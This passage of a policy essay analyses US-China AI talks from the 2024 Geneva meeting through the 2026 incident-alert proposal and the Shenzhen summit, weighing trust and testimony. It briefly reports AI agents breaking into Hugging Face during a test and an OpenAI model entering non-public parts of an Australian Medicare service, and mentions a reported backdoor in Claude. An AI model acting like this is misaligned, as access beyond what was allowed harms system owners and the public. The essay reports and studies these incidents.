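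A mismatch like this can create suspicion even if nobody is acting in bad faith. An American who asks how Chinese laboratories test their models and gets a speech about great-power relations may conclude that the other side is hiding something, even though the Chinese diplomat may not know the answer.

Center later blamed China's "scripted" diplomacy, which he said did not work for an issue as new and fluid as AI. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* cites other American veterans of the talks, who said it was hard to get Chinese participants who had authority to negotiate and would do more than repeat prepared points.

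Xiao gives nearly the opposite account, writing that Beijing has consistently asked for substantive technical engagement and objected to politicised discussion. Both accounts could be honest, because a Chinese official might see a question about misuse as political, and an American might see a complaint about chips that way. But Xiao concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which partly supports Center's complaint.

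Little followed directly from Geneva. Jake Sullivan discussed AI with Xi in Beijing that August, but the American summary listed no result.

### The nuclear statement

American officials had hoped that the Geneva talks would quickly produce a shared commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi announced that commitment six months after the talks, in November 2024, at their last meeting, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit.

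The United States had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, so it gave up nothing new. China's agreement was more significant because, as Camp and Bachman recount, China had declined a year earlier to join an American-proposed declaration on the responsible military use of AI, perhaps to avoid limiting its own options.

In Kydd's terms, though, the statement was a weak signal. Hardly any leader wants software to start a nuclear war, so an expansionist government could have signed the statement as readily as a peaceful one. It provided for no inspections, and neither side had to reveal how its nuclear forces use AI. Sullivan, who has called the statement substantive, worked for Biden at the time and has an interest in its reputation.

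### Delays in 2026

China was the first to announce that Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to reopen the talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman announcing the agreement on May 19th, after Trump had left Beijing. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, the White House had not confirmed the agreement, though Trump had spoken on Fox News about discussing AI guardrails with Xi. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also say the two sides had not yet made the dialogue formal.

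The reported date of the talks then kept changing. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24th. A Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October", according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. On September 7th, two unnamed sources told Reuters to expect a meeting in the middle of the month, while a White House official said that none was planned, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

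American officials wanted at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi arrived. Their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical knowledge and the power to negotiate, which would have addressed the complaints about Geneva. They had also suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent cyberattacks.

The talks on AI took up part of a trade meeting on September 20th between Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic affairs, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Reuters had earlier named Ding Xuexiang, a more senior official who coordinates China's policies on AI and semiconductors, as a possible leader of the Chinese side. Beijing may have sent its trade negotiator to show that it considered AI one item in a larger bargain, or just because he was already making the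 trip.

Distrust probably contributed to the delay. The talks came within two weeks of the American accusations about distillation and Beijing's threat to retaliate. But large governments also postpone meetings because schedules conflict or agencies disagree about who should go. Nobody involved has publicly explained why the dates changed.

US chip controls may have become less of an obstacle to talks about AI. China has often asked the United States to ease them as a condition for talking. Before the Manhattan meeting, an adviser to China's government said Beijing might no longer feel the need to ask, because Chinese laboratories had released so many impressive models since April. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the discussion did not cover chip controls. If the adviser was right, China became easier to talk to as it became a stronger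 competitor, which a simple version of the structural explanation would not predict.

### The September agreement

After the meeting, Bessent said that the AI dialogue had been established, that it might resume in two months, and that he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. In Beijing's first public description of the talks, reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesman mentioned AI in one sentence, after tariffs and the new trade and investment councils.

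Accounts of the summit agreed much more closely than those from Geneva had. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange "by November 2026" and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed the same three results. The main differences were that the American text used the term "Super Intelligence" and Xinhua put the next round "in November". The two governments had presumably negotiated the wording, and neither used its statement to accuse the other. CBS News reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

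In a speech in early November, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither subject.

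The separate round does not appear to have taken place, though officials may have met in secret. The governments had not announced a date by November 17th, and by early December there was no public sign of a meeting. The Korea Times had suggested that "the next exchange" might mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, both governments can say they kept the September agreement, but a presidential meeting that also covers subjects such as tariffs and Taiwan is a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

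### Whether anyone would believe a warning

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that it required the two sides only to accept that they shared vulnerabilities, not to establish strategic trust first. He thinks it needs named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. EconoTimes notes that the governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning.

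In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

Suppose that happened, and Beijing thought an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would call to say it was an accident after 90% of accidents, and would falsely say the same after 40% of attacks. If Washington called, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack would fall from 50% to about 31%. If no call came, it would rise to about 86%. But if Beijing thought Washington was as likely to make that call after an attack as after an accident, the call would not change its estimate.

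Sun is only partly right. A government needs little trust to send a warning, because it is in its own interest to stop the other side from retaliating over an accident. In the formula from the restraint game, *A* would be zero or less, since being the only side to warn is no worse than neither side warning. The government receiving the warning does need some trust, or a way to check it.

The example also shows that having a channel can be dangerous, because silence becomes alarming. A government may fail to call because it does not know what one of its companies has done. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. Australia's government did not learn of this until September, according to a November report in Information Age. A three-month delay would make the channel useless in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told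 Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the plan. Xiao describes a similar gap, in which companies have most of the knowledge about frontier models but governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have not worked reliably in crises. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing may have thought that answering would make the American action look acceptable. Chinese officials might refuse a call about AI for the same reason.

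### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in public when they met in Shenzhen on November 19th. But their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but his descriptions of the agreement varied. As quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later spoke of launching a "major military operation".

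A drone that chooses its own target on a battlefield would break the first of these promises, but it might be consistent with the other two as long as a general had ordered the operation. Both armed forces are buying autonomous systems, so the narrower version would restrict them much less.

Xinhua did not report any military agreement. In its account, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a phrase that could cover weapons but could also apply to chatbots. Trump was also vague. He told NBC News that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump* (2026), a version of a Reuters story in the Danish newspaper B.T. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation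 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

The presidents probably did discuss the subject and express similar views, since Chinese officials had already called for human control of weapons. It is less certain that they made an agreement. Bessent had just returned from the trip and called the understanding one of its major achievements, so he had reason to make it sound firm. Chinese officials may have avoided mentioning it because they had not cleared the wording with the armed forces, or because Xi had spoken only in general terms. Either way, the two governments could later disagree about what Xi had promised, and each could accuse the other of breaking its word.

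### How each side explains the other's offers

Chinese officials and experts often suspect that Americans talk about safety to preserve their country's lead. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University was "not that optimistic" before the September summit. He expected a statement of principles and perhaps some separate steps by each country, and said a more concrete agreement might need "some accident or crisis". George Chen, of the American advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China saw America's "zero sum" approach as the main problem.

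Chinese state media and commentators voiced a different suspicion in July, according to Asia Times (2026). They said Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. The two suspicions rest on opposite ideas about who is winning, but in both, an American offer to talk is a tactic, so a sincere offer would be hard to recognize.

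American officials can also see China's reluctance to hold formal talks as evasion, and some suspect that it is enthusiastic about informal talks because it can use them for spying.

Xiao divides the blame more evenly than most. She says Washington wants to discuss shared dangers while treating China's frontier models as a strategic threat and adding restrictions. She also describes distrust spreading into security. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of internet-connected power inverters. China's vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned employees from using the model. She advised against new sanctions immediately before a dialogue, but the November chip rule went against this advice.

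The American complaint that Chinese negotiators lack authority could also apply to Washington. Bessent leads the talks but cannot bind Congress, so a Chinese official might reasonably ask whether Congress would later override a promise from the Treasury. China may try to solve the problem on its side. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Party could be ready to create a "leading group" for AI, the kind of committee it uses for subjects that involve several agencies. That would help Americans know whom to talk to, though it would not necessarily make Chinese negotiators less cautious.

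### Track-two dialogues

Much of the conversation between the two countries takes place outside government. Camp and Bachman cite a 2024 count of eight US-China dialogues on AI since 2022 that involved non-officials. Two were specifically about the safety and governance of frontier AI. Foreign-policy and military experts dominated most of the eight, and few engineers or people from industry took part.

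Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua began the longest-running dialogue, on AI and national security, in 2019. Its early leaders included John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. It continued through the pandemic, three American administrations and the two years when the governments held no AI talks.

Its most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, which it publishes in instalments. The glossary is useful because much of the confusion between the two countries comes from translation. Negotiators who define "autonomous weapon" differently could sign the same ban and each believe the other had broken it.

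In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview recorded at a United Nations conference, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discuss their seven years of experience with a track-two dialogue on AI and national security. They talk about the value of continuing the dialogue through periods of strategic competition and about shared fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

It is harder to show that the dialogue changed what either government did. Its participants had worked on military AI for five years before Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement. They may have helped bring it about, but American officials had also been asking China directly for the same promise.

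Some American officials are sceptical of track-two meetings and allege that China sends spies to them, but they have not published evidence. The claim is plausible, since an intelligence service would be interested in meetings attended by former American officials. But a Chinese scholar who reports to Beijing may be doing what the organisers want, because track-two talks are supposed to carry ideas back to governments. Former American officials talk to Washington for the same reason. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a scholar from a spy, and the difference may depend mostly on what the person asks about.

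Suspicion also keeps people away from the talks. Xiao says Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and need to be able to take part without fearing trouble for their institutions or their future travel. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. If the most cautious experts stay home, the dialogues, which already lack technical knowledge, will have even less of it.

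### How reliable the testimony is

Hardly any of this testimony comes from Chinese officials. Center led an American team and can criticise his counterparts by name in the press. No Chinese official who was in Geneva appears to have given a comparable account. Xiao, Jiang and Sun are scholars who may know what officials think, but they cannot say much in public that contradicts the Party, and there is no sign that they attended the talks.

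Participants also have reputations to protect. A negotiator whose talks produced little tends to remember the other side's rigidity better than his own team's mistakes. Center commented more than two years after Geneva, when he already knew how little the talks had produced. People who organise dialogues have the opposite bias, because they need governments and donors to believe that dialogue works.

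Secrecy makes these biases hard to correct. Even the subject of the Geneva meeting is uncertain. Brookings says it focused on military uses of AI, but the two governments described a wider discussion of risk and safety, and Camp and Bachman mention neither defence ministry among the participants. A transcript would show what was discussed, but officials might speak even less freely if they expected it to become public.

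The testimony is most credible when people admit something inconvenient, as when Xiao admitted that Beijing lacked a public agenda and Bessent acknowledged in November that American and Chinese interests may diverge.

### Whether agreement has to wait for trust

George Chen said after the Manhattan meeting that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun's comments about the alert system, in the same article, suggest the opposite. Much of the record supports Chen. The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden, the Americans did not get the working group they wanted, and officials apparently missed their November meeting.

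There are possible reasons other than distrust. Biden's term ended, both governments put trade first in 2026, and China may have wanted time to work out its own position. In 2024, when relations were poor and the chip controls were already in force, the two governments still agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations, and the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. China's ambassador publicly thanked the Americans.

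None of these agreements required a government to open a laboratory, give up a weapon or accept a disadvantage if the other side cheated. The stalled proposals would have required more. A technical working group, for instance, would have had to discuss how each country's models fail. Both views are therefore right, but about different agreements. Washington and Beijing can agree without much trust when a broken promise would do them little harm, but a limit on training frontier models would seriously harm a country that obeyed it alone.

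Small agreements, which Jervis recommended, might build enough trust for larger ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, and Xiao suggests starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals, which neither government wants. So far, there is little visible progress from one step to the next. The nuclear statement did not lead to inspections or even regular meetings, and Bessent's understanding in Shenzhen was another unwritten commitment to human control.

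Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. By then they could at least name the officials who will answer each other's calls about AI incidents. That would take almost no trust, so if they fail to do it, lack of interest or poor organisation may be as much to blame as suspicion.
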